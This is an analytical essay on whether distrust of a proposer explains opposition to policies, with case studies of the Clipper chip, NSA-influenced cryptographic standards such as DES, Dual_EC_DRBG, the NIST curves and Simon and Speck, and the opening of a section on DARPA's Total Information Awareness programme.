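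The same students also rated a plan higher when it ran against its supporters' expected leanings. With Republican support, the generous plan averaged 4.94 and the stringent one 3.70. With Democratic support, the stringent plan averaged 4.59 and the generous one 3.88, although that difference was only marginally significant. Cohen had not predicted this. One of his explanations, drawing on work by Eagly, Chaiken and Wood, is that people trust speakers who argue against their own interests or assumed bias. Voters make the same inference about an unlikely sponsor such as Nixon. Cohen also suggests that people may prefer moderates, or may read a surprising message more carefully.

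The finding that policy information weakens the effect of party labels is also consistent with a reasonable discount, since people should rely less on the source as they learn more about the measure. It does not show that they reduce their reliance by the right amount. To test that, an experimenter would have to tell people how reliable the source and the new information were, then compare their answers with those given by Bayes' rule.

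The fading of the source's effect that Hovland and Weiss recorded may be either a bias wearing off or a loss of useful evidence. A student who was right to doubt Pravda in the first week had no better reason to believe it in the fifth.

### From a survey answer to a real programme

Experimenters make sure that people read the text and notice the source, but outside the laboratory people may miss one or both. According to the research digest PoliSciData, researchers tested 70 real news articles about political proposals, each with and without its party labels, on a total of 12,177 Americans. The labels had mostly modest effects, smaller than in many experiments with artificial texts.

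Nemčok and colleagues studied a welfare cut using a natural quasi-experiment, in which events rather than researchers determined what people were exposed to. Supporters of the governing parties became more favorable to the cut after their parties adopted it, even though it clashed with their ideology. Because these people already supported the parties, the study provides little evidence about how people respond to a proposer they distrust.

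Answering a survey also doesn't commit people to anything, while a real programme may ask them to install software, pay more or give up data. Choice experiments on contact-tracing apps are closer to real decisions because participants must weigh the provider against other features. But these experiments still leave out the officials, firms and campaigners who can stop a programme before the public has to decide.

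## The Clipper chip and the conflict of interest in its design

On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a microchip that would encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority decode them. It relied on key escrow, an arrangement in which third parties hold copies of the encryption keys. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed the system. Because the NSA both protects American government communications and breaks foreign codes, it had reasons to want the public's encryption to be strong and reasons to want it weak. This conflict of interest is an obvious explanation for the chip's failure, but there are several competing explanations.

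### The risk each side saw

The dispute began in 1992, when AT&T announced a device that sat between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's existing public cipher. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) reports that officials worried criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. They persuaded AT&T to use the NSA's system instead and agreed to buy a large number of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the DES model. Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, describes the NSA's plans as hurried, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 1994) told a Senate subcommittee that work on key escrow had begun about five years earlier.

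The FBI had warned in a classified 1992 report that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary" for crime, as Jarvis and Martin recount in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. Many opponents feared the government more than criminals. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the free encryption program PGP, told the Senate in 1996 that democracies sometimes elect very bad people, and that the wrong technology could let such a government watch everyone who opposed it. His objection applies to any system that gives the state access, whichever agency designs it.

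The administration did not propose to ban other encryption. The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) directed the attorney general to ask manufacturers to install the chip, and it required the government to be open about police access to the keys. In February 1994 the Commerce Department approved the design as the Escrowed Encryption Standard, which was voluntary for federal agencies. The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) promised that Americans could go on buying any encryption they liked. Companies needed a licence to export strong encryption, which the law classed as a munition. As an incentive to use the chip, the statement said the government would now let them sell products containing it in most countries.

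### How the chip gave the police access

Two Clipper telephones began a call by agreeing on a session key, an 80-bit number used only for that call. Their chips then encrypted the conversation with Skipjack, a secret cipher that the NSA had designed. Each chip also had a serial number, its own permanent unit key and a family key shared by all the chips.

Before the conversation started, the chip sent a 128-bit package called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the 80-bit session key, encrypted with the chip's unit key, along with the chip's 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum that the receiving chip used to check that the package was valid. The sending chip encrypted the whole package with the family key. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it had a valid package.

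The police could decode a call in four steps.

1. They obtained legal authority for a wiretap and recorded the encrypted call.
2. They opened the access field with a special decoder containing the family key, and read the chip's serial number.
3. They sent the serial number and proof of their authority to two escrow agents, each of which held one component of the unit key.
4. They combined the two components to get the unit key, used it to recover the session key, and decrypted the call.

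Neither component revealed anything about the unit key by itself, so a single corrupt escrow agent could not decode a call. The design was weaker once the agents had released both components, because the unit key never changed and anyone who kept it could decrypt every call the chip had made or would make. A company raised this problem when NIST asked for public comments. NIST replied that controlling the use of the unit key was outside the scope of the standard, though later chips could include technical controls.

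When a wiretap ended, the police had to certify that they had stopped decrypting, and on the prototype decoder somebody had to end the access by hand. The owner of a Clipper chip could not change its key after that, because a chip that accepted new keys would let its owner escape escrow. The safeguards depended on how officials behaved, so it was reasonable to ask who those officials were.

### Where the proposer affected the design

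According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigned against the chip, Congress had tried to limit the NSA's role in civilian computer standards with the Computer Security Act of 1987. The White House announcement credited the chip to "government engineers" and did not name the NSA. *Clinton Announces New System to Protect Communications* (Fuller, 1993), a government news story from the same day, said that NIST had developed the chip. NIST later told the Senate that the concepts came from the NSA.

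The NSA's involvement mattered most for Skipjack, the chip's cipher. An agency that breaks codes could benefit from a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that lets its designer read messages without the key. A trapdoor would let the agency bypass official access, which required legal authority and the cooperation of two escrow agents. Outsiders could not look for one because the NSA had classified the cipher.

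The government had two reasons for this secrecy. Anyone who knew the cipher could build a device that used it without sending a valid access field, and so get strong encryption that the police could not read. Publication would also have revealed techniques that the NSA used to protect classified information. This second problem arose only because the NSA designed the cipher. A civilian designer could have used a published cipher, but would still have needed a way to stop people from removing the escrow feature.

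The choice of escrow agents raised a similar concern. In 1993 the White House promised that "two independent entities" would hold the keys. In 1994 it chose NIST and a division of the Treasury, which were both part of the executive branch, as was the FBI. NIST had also worked with the NSA on the standard and reviewed the public's objections to it. By June 1994 a government working group was looking at possible agents outside the Cabinet departments.

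NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) reports that 22 federal organisations, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals commented on the draft standard, and that nearly all the commenters outside government opposed it.

| Objection | Industry organisations (of 22) | Individuals (of 276) |
|---|---|---|
| The government had not announced the details of the escrow system | 19 | 213 |
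| The cipher was secret | 15 | 193 |
| The system might infringe individual rights | 10 | 199 |
| The standard might lead to a ban on other encryption | 5 | 200 |
| It would make US firms less competitive abroad | 8 | 28 |
| The NSA had helped to develop it | none listed | 12 |
| The government could not be trusted to run the escrow system | 1 | 6 |

Few people objected to the NSA by name. Most objected to features that would have worried them less if they had trusted the government, such as the secret cipher and the missing details of the escrow system. The individual totals also exaggerate how many people reached these views independently. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, collected and forwarded 225 of the 298 comments from industry and individuals, and most of the comments repeated its points.

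On the day of the announcement, EFF (1993) praised the process and questioned the need for a secret standard, but did not reject the plan outright.

NIST answered that the technical benefits of the standard did not depend on who held the keys. That is true of the cipher's strength, but it does not show whether the safeguards will work. In its announcement, NIST called the standard "technically sound", which described the mechanism better than the institutions around it.

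### The outside review of Skipjack

The White House had promised to let respected outsiders examine the cipher, and five experts accepted NIST's invitation. Their *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993), published in July, found no significant risk that anyone could break Skipjack in the next 30 to 40 years by trying every key. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer than that of DES, so it had about 17 million times as many possible keys. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would be 36 years before such an attack on Skipjack cost as little as one on DES did in 1993.

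The reviewers also found no significant risk that Skipjack could be broken by an attack faster than trying every key. They ran statistical tests, looked for weak keys and examined whether the cipher was vulnerable to differential cryptanalysis, which compares the encryptions of slightly different messages. They concluded that Skipjack would remain strong even if an attacker knew exactly how it worked. Keeping the design secret protected police access and the NSA's techniques, but it was not needed to keep users' messages secure.

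This was real evidence in the cipher's favour, but sceptics had reasons to want more. The reviewers acknowledged that an evaluation on the NSA's scale would have taken many years of work, so they focused on the agency's design and evaluation process. NSA staff helped program and run some of the tests. One reviewer, David Maher of AT&T, was also working on the chip's use in AT&T's telephone device. Nobody outside the small group could repeat the analysis.

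The review also did not address much of what people doubted. The reviewers postponed judging the whole system because the government was still designing parts of it, including key escrow, so a sceptic could accept every conclusion about Skipjack and still distrust the people who would hold the keys.

The NSA published Skipjack on 24 June 1998, after the chip had failed. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) reported their first week of analysis in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*. Their main result was an attack on an altered version that left out three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations, a basic way of combining bits. The attack did not break the version in the chip, but it showed that a tiny change could make the cipher very weak. These early results were consistent with the reviewers' judgement and gave no sign of a trapdoor, though it had been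 reasonable to suspect one in 1993.

### Blaze's discovery

Matt Blaze found a different problem with the NSA's help. After he and a colleague posted a neutral summary of an NSA briefing online, the agency invited him to its headquarters, gave him samples of Tessera, a computer card that used a related escrow chip, and agreed that he could publish his findings. Blaze decided to test the system's safeguard against people using Skipjack without giving the police access.

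Clipper's safeguard against users evading police access depended on a 16-bit checksum in the access field. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not check whether the field contained a usable copy of the session key. It could only check that the checksum matched the current call. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a user who generated random access fields would need 65,536 tries on average to find one that passed. The user could then call any ordinary Clipper telephone with the full protection of Skipjack, and the police would find nothing useful in the access field.

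In his draft paper, Blaze put the delay at 28 minutes, too long for someone waiting to start a telephone call. The delay would have mattered less for email, one of the uses the NSA intended for Tessera. A 32-bit checksum would have multiplied the work by 65,536 and lengthened the delay to about three and a half years.

The designers had known about this weakness, according to a NIST fact sheet that Ferguson (1994) reposted in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*. Companies had opposed any checksum because a transmission error in the access field could stop a call from working. They eventually accepted one, provided the whole field stayed within 128 bits. The designers had also lengthened the serial number from 25 to 32 bits to leave room for several chip manufacturers. The serial number and the 80-bit session key left 16 bits for the checksum. If the designers had kept the shorter serial number,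 the same attack would have taken about two and a half days.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* pointed out that the attack did not expose anyone's calls to eavesdroppers, and that people who wanted to avoid police access would find it easier to use another encryption device or to encrypt a message before the chip did. This was a fair answer to Blaze, but it conceded a larger weakness. Although the chip could give the police access to people who used it as intended, a careful criminal had several ways around it. NIST had also told the Senate that the police could not detect double encryption until they had removed the chip's layer.

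The flaw made the chip worse for the government and, if anything, better for a user who wanted to avoid surveillance, so it has little to do with distrust of the NSA's motives. But it damaged the government's reputation for expertise, especially after the New York Times reported it at the top of its front page.

### The government's defence

The administration had a serious case for the chip, which gave the police no new legal powers and used a stronger cipher than DES. Most Americans' phone calls had almost no protection against eavesdropping, so even a user who expected the police to have access would gain protection from everyone else.

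Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, defended the chip in a Wired article excerpted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *1994* (2005). He mocked critics who wanted to make wiretapping impossible because they would not trust the escrow agents, the courts or anybody else. He joked that this was their revenge for missing Woodstock to do trigonometry homework. He had a reasonable point that every lawful search relies on officials to follow the rules. But a person could accept court-ordered wiretaps and still object to this system. A traditional wiretap begins with a suspect, while escrow required the government to hold keys for everyone who bought the chip. Blaze thought such a database would be a very attractive target for eavesdroppers.

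The size of the risk was also in doubt. Dorothy Denning, a leading supporter of the chip who had helped review Skipjack, later told Jarvis and Martin that the FBI "was not having all that much trouble" with encryption. Blaze notes that investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 legal wiretaps in 2010, and that it never prevented them from getting evidence. Those figures would miss any wiretap that police did not attempt because they expected encryption to defeat it. Baker told Jarvis and Martin in 2021 that the NSA had been right and that the harm from unbreakable encryption was only beginning.

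The government promised that the chip would be voluntary, but some commenters feared that it would lead to a ban on other encryption. NIST attributed many of their comments to "misunderstanding or skepticism". According to MIT OpenCourseWare, documents EPIC obtained in 1995 showed the FBI had concluded in 1993 that the chip could succeed only if the government outlawed the alternatives. The FBI also planned to push for such a law. A ban was not the administration's policy, but the commenters were right that an important part of the government wanted one.

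### What sank the chip and the policy

The chip and the wider policy of key escrow failed at different times, so an explanation of one failure may not fit the other. In a July 1994 letter, Vice President Al Gore signalled a retreat from the chip toward escrow in software. The administration kept promoting key escrow in other forms until about the end of 1997.

The chip had obvious commercial problems. Companies could increasingly add encryption in software at almost no extra cost, while a programmed Clipper chip cost $26, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*. Clipper telephones could not make encrypted calls to other kinds of telephone, so early buyers had few people to call. AT&T's device was the only full product to use the chip. Blaze believes the market would have rejected the chip even if the government had solved the problems of trust and technology.

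The NSA's secret cipher added to the cost because it had to be in tamper-resistant hardware. NIST estimated that a specialised laboratory could still defeat this protection in one to four years by spending $1 million to $4 million. But a public cipher would probably not have made the chip cheap enough. NIST had found it difficult to design secure escrow in software, which users can easily change. Most of the extra cost therefore came from escrow itself, and a more trusted proposer would have faced it too.

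Blaze's discovery may have hastened the chip's end, since Gore's letter came only weeks after the publicity. Blaze says only that his paper may have helped speed up the failure. EFF later cited both the flaw and massive public opposition. The flaw cannot explain the end of the wider policy, which continued for three more years.

People also disagree about how much free encryption software mattered. Crypto Museum credits programs such as PGP with causing the chip's early end. Denning told Jarvis and Martin that PGP had "no impact at all" because it was too hard for most people to use, and other interviewees also found it difficult. The programs did show that people could get strong encryption without the government's help, even if few did.

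Jarvis and Martin, at Royal Holloway, University of London, interviewed 11 people who took part in the debate and argue that industry's fear of losing foreign customers was decisive for the policy as a whole. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, said everybody understood that the policy would not work if companies opposed it. Only Richard George, a former NSA technical director, did not see industry as a major influence. He credited court rulings against the encryption rules and public anger about privacy.

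Events also support the argument about exports. In October 1996 the government offered to let companies export stronger encryption if they promised to develop "key recovery", the new name for key escrow. Eleven companies formed an alliance to work on it, and more than fifty eventually joined. Companies had become more willing to cooperate with the same government once it offered better terms, although Jarvis and Martin doubt that all of them meant to keep their promise. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to support key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. American companies then had little hope of selling escrowed products worldwide.

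The study is a limited test of whether the proposer mattered. Its interviewees were recalling events from about 25 years earlier, and some had reputations to protect. Jim Bidzos, whose company sold encryption and led much of the lobbying, said that lobbying made the difference. Jarvis and Martin did not include distrust of the NSA among the explanations they compared. They took four from earlier research: public knowledge of cryptography, court cases, conflict with Congress and industry's fears about exports.

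The explanation they favour may include some of that distrust. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose calls the US government could decode. NIST told the Senate that the foreign governments most likely to buy such products were those that did not see the United States as a primary threat. But these customers would have had the same objection if a different American agency had designed the chip, because they were worried about who could decode their calls, and the product was built to let the US government do so.

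### How much the proposer explains

In July 1996, the government revised the policy so that trusted private companies would hold the keys instead of federal agencies. This should have satisfied people who mainly objected to the executive branch holding both components, but the policy still failed. That is only a rough test of how much the objection mattered, because the same government was proposing the policy and three years of argument had hardened opinions.

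If a trusted civilian agency had proposed the same chip, it would have faced less suspicion of a trapdoor. The agency might also have published the cipher, removing one of the most common objections. But the chip would probably still have failed, because it was expensive, criminals could avoid it, and foreign customers did not want it. The NSA's conflict of interest does more to explain why the opposition was so broad, and why an outside review did little to calm it, than why the chip failed.

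The identity of the proposer may also have made it harder to challenge industry's claim that escrowed products would not sell abroad. Baker told Jarvis and Martin that nobody looked very closely at that claim. He thought the government might have found a workable arrangement, such as giving Turkish courts control of the keys for products sold in Turkey. But the NSA was in no position to dispute the claim, because "nobody relies on [the] NSA for market studies".

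## Suspicion of the NSA checked against later facts

People who suspected a trapdoor in Skipjack had to wait five years before they could look for one, and most suspicions about a proposer are never tested. Cryptography is an exception, because a published cipher stays the same for decades while researchers keep attacking it, and old documents and programs sometimes surface. Four standards that the NSA designed or influenced have now been studied enough to compare what people suspected with what they later learned.

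### The Data Encryption Standard

DES, the cipher in AT&T's original telephone device, began as an IBM design in the early 1970s. The NSA advised IBM on it, and the government adopted it in 1977. DES encrypts 64 bits at a time over 16 rounds. In each round, eight substitution tables replace groups of six bits with groups of four. The other steps only move and combine bits in ways that simple algebra could undo, so the cipher's strength depends on the tables. Critics suspected a trapdoor because the tables changed after the NSA became involved, and neither IBM nor the NSA would explain the final choice.

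Critics also thought the 56-bit key was too short. The academic cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. An internal NSA history, later declassified, shows that the agency had wanted a 48-bit key.

The suspicion about the tables was wrong. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis. They found that DES resisted it surprisingly well, and that versions with randomly chosen tables were far easier to break. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that his team had known about the technique since 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. They had kept quiet because explaining their choices would have revealed the attack.

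Critics were right that the DES key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. But this criticism did not depend on the NSA's motives, since anyone could calculate the number of possible keys and estimate the price of a machine to search them.

The NSA's assurances did not distinguish between the strong part of DES, its tables, and the weak part, its key. *How to design an elliptic-curve signature system* (2014) reproduces a June 1992 statement in which the agency said it was "unaware of any weaknesses in the DES" when the standard was properly implemented and used as intended. That was a fair description of the tables, but it was hard to reconcile with fifteen years of published arguments about the key.

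### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption needs random numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess. A computer usually calculates a long stream of them from a small amount of real randomness, which it keeps as a secret internal state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate the rest of the stream. The NSA designed one such generator, Dual_EC_DRBG. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it in November 2005, according to Ashur and Luykx's slides, *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*. NIST adopted it in 2006.

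The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding Q to itself e times gives the point eQ. *Dual_Ec_Drbg backdoor* explains that eQ is easy to calculate from e and Q, but that nobody can feasibly work out e from the two points alone. A designer could therefore pick a secret e, publish Q and P = eQ, and be the only person who knows how the points are related.

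That person could predict the generator's output as follows.

1. The generator has a secret state, s. It calculates the point sQ, takes one of its coordinates, drops 16 of the 256 bits and outputs the other 240.
2. It then calculates sP and uses a coordinate of that point as its next state.
3. The eavesdropper sees the 240 bits and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16, which gives a list of candidates for the point sQ.
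4. The eavesdropper multiplies each candidate by e. For the correct candidate the result is e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP, which reveals the next state.
5. The eavesdropper checks which candidate state correctly predicts the next output, and can then predict everything that follows.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described this possibility at a conference in August 2007. They showed that whoever had chosen the points could know e, but they did not accuse the NSA of knowing it. The standard included no explanation of how the points were chosen.

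In September 2013, news organisations revealed an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption, using internal documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) puts the programme's cost at $250 million a year and says its aims included to "insert vulnerabilities" into systems and to influence standards. According to the leaked documents, as described in *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (Menn, 2017), the agency had guided Dual_EC_DRBG through four ISO meetings and regarded its approval as a success. Reuters also reported that the US government had paid the security company RSA $10 million to include the generator in a widely used software kit. NIST advised against using the generator in September 2013 and later removed it from its standard, and ISO also withdrew its endorsement.

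The NSA has not confirmed that the leaked documents are authentic, and nobody outside the agency has produced the number e. The case for a deliberate backdoor is still very strong, because the documents describe such a programme and the design has exactly the opening the programme would need. Trust caused the harm in this case. The generator stayed in the standards for six years after the public warning, probably in part because NIST and ISO had endorsed it.

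### The elliptic-curve seeds

In 2000 NIST adopted a digital signature standard that included a set of elliptic curves. Each curve depends on a seed, an arbitrary 20-byte number. The designer runs the seed through a hash function, which scrambles it unpredictably, and uses the result to set one of the curve's coefficients. Nobody can choose a curve first and then find a seed that produces it.

A designer can still try many seeds. If the NSA had known of a secret weakness affecting one curve in a million, it could have found a weak curve after about a million attempts, and the published seed would have looked as random as any other. The hash therefore reassured only people who knew where the seeds came from. The NSA had supplied the seeds without explanation, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

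According to Bernstein and Lange, the 2013 reports led people to ask whether the NSA had put vulnerabilities into NIST's other standards. Koblitz and Menezes (2015) argued in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* that the NSA was unlikely to have exploited a weakness that outside researchers had missed for more than 15 years. In 2017 Bernstein and Lange told Koblitz and Menezes about a technique that might have exploited 70 bits of freedom in the choice of seed, or about 10²¹ possible choices.

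The NSA could not settle the argument by explaining how it chose the seeds for the elliptic curves in FIPS 186-4, because it seems to have lost that information. The usual story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had hashed a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the exact words. He died in 2023. In 2019, NIST told Steve Weis that it had no records, in reply to his freedom-of-information request, *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*.

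In October 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal version of its Claude model had found how the seeds were generated. The model tested whether they looked like output from the random number generators in common software of the 1990s, and one generator fitted. That generator's calculations can be run backward, so the model could recover its starting value, which was the time on the computer's clock. The seed for P-256, the most familiar of the curves, was the 1,842nd candidate from a run that began on 16 August 1997.

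Anthropic sells Claude and so gains from the story, but the result can be checked without trusting the company. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier. According to *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026), he wrote his own program from the description and reproduced the seeds.

The generator produced roughly twice as many usable seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the others. For P-256 it passed over an earlier candidate, the 876th. Valsorda allowed for this when he estimated how much choice the NSA could have had. He assumed the agency could have started the generator at any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998 and picked any of the first 16 suitable candidates from each run. That gives about a billion choices, or 30 bits of freedom, a trillion times fewer than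 the technique from 2017 required. For the NSA to expect to find a weak curve this way, a secret weakness would have to affect at least about one suitable curve in a billion. He concludes that this leaves no room for a backdoor that only the NSA could use.

The discovery makes it much less plausible that the NSA deliberately chose weak curves, though it does not prove that the curves have no weaknesses. The suspicion had still been reasonable. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, calls it "not without reason" because the NSA had put a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG.

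### Simon and Speck

Simon and Speck are two families of ciphers for devices with little computing power. The NSA published them in 2013, and the United States proposed them for an ISO standard the following year, soon after the revelations about Dual_EC_DRBG. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, told Menn, "I don't trust the designers." Several delegates feared that the NSA was promoting the ciphers because it knew how to break them. Ashur and Luykx recall that at a 2015 meeting in India, an NSA delegate who had worked on Dual_EC_DRBG called it the elephant in the room and said that the agency had apologised and that it was time to move on.

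National standards bodies voted on the proposal three times. The first ballot was 15 to 8 in favour, or 65% excluding the 26 abstentions. The NSA then removed the smaller and weaker versions, and the second ballot was 15 to 7 (68%). The third was 14 to 8 (64%). Ashur and Luykx give the threshold as two thirds, which only the second ballot met. The NSA's *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper* puts the effective requirement at 75%, which no ballot met. In April 2018 the countries at a meeting in Wuhan voted 8 to 4 to cancel the project, with 4 abstentions.

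The committee said it made the decision because its experts did not understand the ciphers' security well enough and the designers had refused to disclose more about how they had made them. It added that the decision was not a judgement on the ciphers' quality. Cipher designers normally publish a rationale that describes the attacks they tried and explains choices such as the number of rounds. The NSA did not offer one until 2017, and Ashur and Luykx say it contained almost no security analysis beyond what outsiders had already published. At a meeting in Berlin that year, the agency's representatives declined to say whether they knew of any attacks that academics had not found.

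Ashur and Luykx were hardly neutral, since they took part in the dispute and celebrated its outcome in a 2018 talk, *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco*. But the committee's own explanation supports their account of the refusal to give information. Other objections had little to do with trust. Curtis Dukes, who had led the NSA's defensive division, told Menn there were legitimate questions about whether anyone needed the new ciphers. The British delegate Chris Mitchell supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, though he agreed that trust in US government participants was "non-existent".

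Nobody has since published a practical way to break Simon or Speck. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) lists the smallest version of each among ciphers with no known practical break. The best attacks it reports reach 23 of Simon's 32 rounds and 14 of Speck's 22, and even those would take too long to run. Dunkelman, the delegate who did not trust the designers, is one of the paper's authors.

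The margins are narrower for some of the larger versions that ISO was considering by the end. In 2017 the NSA said that the best attacks left more than 25% of the rounds unbroken in every version. Published attacks have since reached 53 of the 68 rounds of one 128-bit version of Simon, which leaves 22%. *Differential Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks on Feistel Ciphers* (Michel, M'foukh and Naya-Plasencia, 2025) extended the attacks on most versions of Simon by another round or two. These attacks remain theoretical, but it was sensible for delegates to ask how the NSA had chosen the number of rounds.

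ISO accepted the ciphers for another use even though the NSA had proposed them. In November 2018, seven months after the vote in Wuhan, it published standards for using both in radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, according to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. The designs and the designer were the same, so the difference must lie in the committees, the uses they had in mind or the way the NSA handled the process.

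### Why silence was such poor evidence

The NSA withheld its reasons in all of these cases, but for different purposes.

| Standard | What people suspected | What they later learned | Why the NSA gave no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES tables, 1977 | A trapdoor | The tables protected DES against an attack that was still secret | The reasons would have revealed the attack |
| DES key, 1977 | It was short enough for the NSA to search | A machine found a key in 56 hours in 1998 | The NSA kept its part in the choice private, but anyone could judge the length |
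| Dual_EC_DRBG, 2005–06 | Whoever chose the two points could predict the output | Leaked documents point strongly to a deliberate backdoor | The reasons would have exposed the backdoor |
| Elliptic-curve seeds, 2000 | The NSA had searched for weak curves | The seeds came from an ordinary generator and a clock | The staff had apparently forgotten and kept no record |
| Simon and Speck, proposed 2014 | The NSA knew how to break them | No practical attack was public by July 2026 | Unknown |

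An outsider who heard no explanation could not tell whether the NSA was protecting a secret defence, was protecting a secret attack, or had lost its notes. Its silence was therefore weak evidence of sabotage. Suppose an audience thinks there is a 10% chance that a design is sabotaged, and that the NSA withholds its reasons for every sabotaged design and for 95% of sound ones. Silence should then raise the audience's estimate only to 10.5%, so its suspicion has to come almost entirely from what it already believes about the agency.

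A published explanation that outsiders could check would have been worth more. For example, the NSA could have derived the curve seeds from the digits of pi, as critics suggested and as a group of European designers later did with their own curves. In the competition that produced AES, the successor to DES, designers published their reasons and attacked one another's ciphers. The DES tables are the hard case, because an honest explanation of them would have helped people attack other ciphers.

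Outsiders could still learn something from a design's structure. Shumow and Ferguson proved without inside information that Dual_EC_DRBG had room for a backdoor that only its maker could use. A trap in the curves would have required a class of weak curves that no other researcher had noticed. Simon and Speck have no comparable pair of unexplained points, so to exploit them the NSA would have needed a general attack that other cryptographers had missed and that a rival intelligence agency might also discover. The agency says it has certified the strongest versions to protect US national security systems, which would be reckless if it knew they were weak. These differences justified much more suspicion of Dual_EC_DRBG than of the others, although the same agency stood behind them all.

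### Why the cases give no base rate

These four cases are too few to show how often the NSA sabotages standards. One of them involved a backdoor, but even if the four were a random sample of everything the agency has worked on, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1% to 81%.

People remember these standards because they argued about them, so the standards are not a random sample. The NSA also designed SHA-2, a family of hash functions that much of the internet relies on, but it rarely appears in such lists because few people objected to it. The list could just as easily make the NSA look too trustworthy, because a backdoor that nobody has found or leaked would count as a sound standard. Outsiders could be nearly sure about Dual_EC_DRBG only because someone leaked documents.

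The exposure of Dual_EC_DRBG caused much of the later suspicion of the NIST curves and of Simon and Speck. Some accusers also had interests of their own. Koblitz and Menezes recall that in the early 1990s supporters of RSA, a patented system, claimed that the NSA had put a backdoor in a rival signature method called DSA. No such backdoor has come to light. Valsorda points out that Bernstein, a prominent critic of the NIST curves, designed a competing curve. That does not make the criticism wrong, but people who discount the NSA's claims because of its motives should treat its critics' claims the same way.

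### What a wrong rejection costs

Refusing a sound standard can still be the right decision if the alternative is nearly as good. If accepting a sabotaged standard does 50 times as much harm as refusing a sound one, an audience should refuse any standard with more than a 2% (1 in 51) chance of sabotage. At a 10% chance, refusing is correct even though nine out of ten refused standards will be sound. Without a good alternative, accepting a sabotaged standard might do only twice as much harm as refusing a sound one, and the audience should then accept any standard with less than a one-in-three chance of sabotage.

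Google's experience with Speck shows that rejecting a cipher because of who designed it can do little harm. Google wanted to encrypt data on cheap Android phones, which lacked the hardware to run AES quickly and so had no encryption at all. It worked on adding Speck to Linux, the software at the core of Android, but gave up because people objected to the cipher's NSA origins, according to LWN's *Adiantum* (2019). Google's engineers built a replacement from other ciphers. One of them said that an early version ran faster than Speck, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA-Designed Speck Algorithm to Be Removed From Linux 4.20*. When Donenfeld removed Speck from Linux, he noted in *crypto: speck - remove Speck* (2018) that nobody had ever used it. The rejection led to some extra engineering work and probably a few months in which new phones went without encryption.

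The harm done by suspicion of the curves is harder to measure. NIST never withdrew them and most specialists kept trusting them, but Valsorda believes the speculation damaged confidence in robust systems. He now recommends the NIST curves over Bernstein's, and adds that the answer has arrived just as newer methods that can withstand quantum computers are due to replace both.

Acting on the suspicion could have done harm in the case of DES. A government that distrusted the NSA's influence on the tables might have replaced them with random ones, which nobody could have accused the agency of rigging. Biham and Shamir's results imply that this would have made the cipher much weaker. Until they published in about 1990, few people outside IBM and the intelligence agencies could have known about the weakness.

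## Total Information Awareness and the terrorism forecasting market

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops technology for the US military, launched a counterterrorism research programme called Total Information Awareness (TIA) in 2002. Congress ended it in September 2003, before DARPA had published any evidence that it worked. TIA left much less evidence to check than the NSA case, in which cryptographers were eventually able to check most of their suspicions. Several people who had worked on TIA blamed its end on misunderstanding and bad communication, but many critics thought they had understood it perfectly well.

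### What DARPA set out to build

In January 2002 DARPA created the Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral, to bring together its counterterrorism software projects, some of which had begun years earlier. Total Information Awareness (TIA) was the effort to combine them into a prototype that intelligence agencies could try out.

The premise of Total Information Awareness was that terrorists have to travel, buy things and communicate, and so leave traces in ordinary records. The National Research Council describes the attacks of 11 September 2001 as the motivating example. The hijackers had taken flying lessons, received deposits from abroad and bought one-way tickets late and with cash. None of this was necessarily illegal, but someone who had seen it all together might have become suspicious.

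DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) explains how a finished system would look for such traces.

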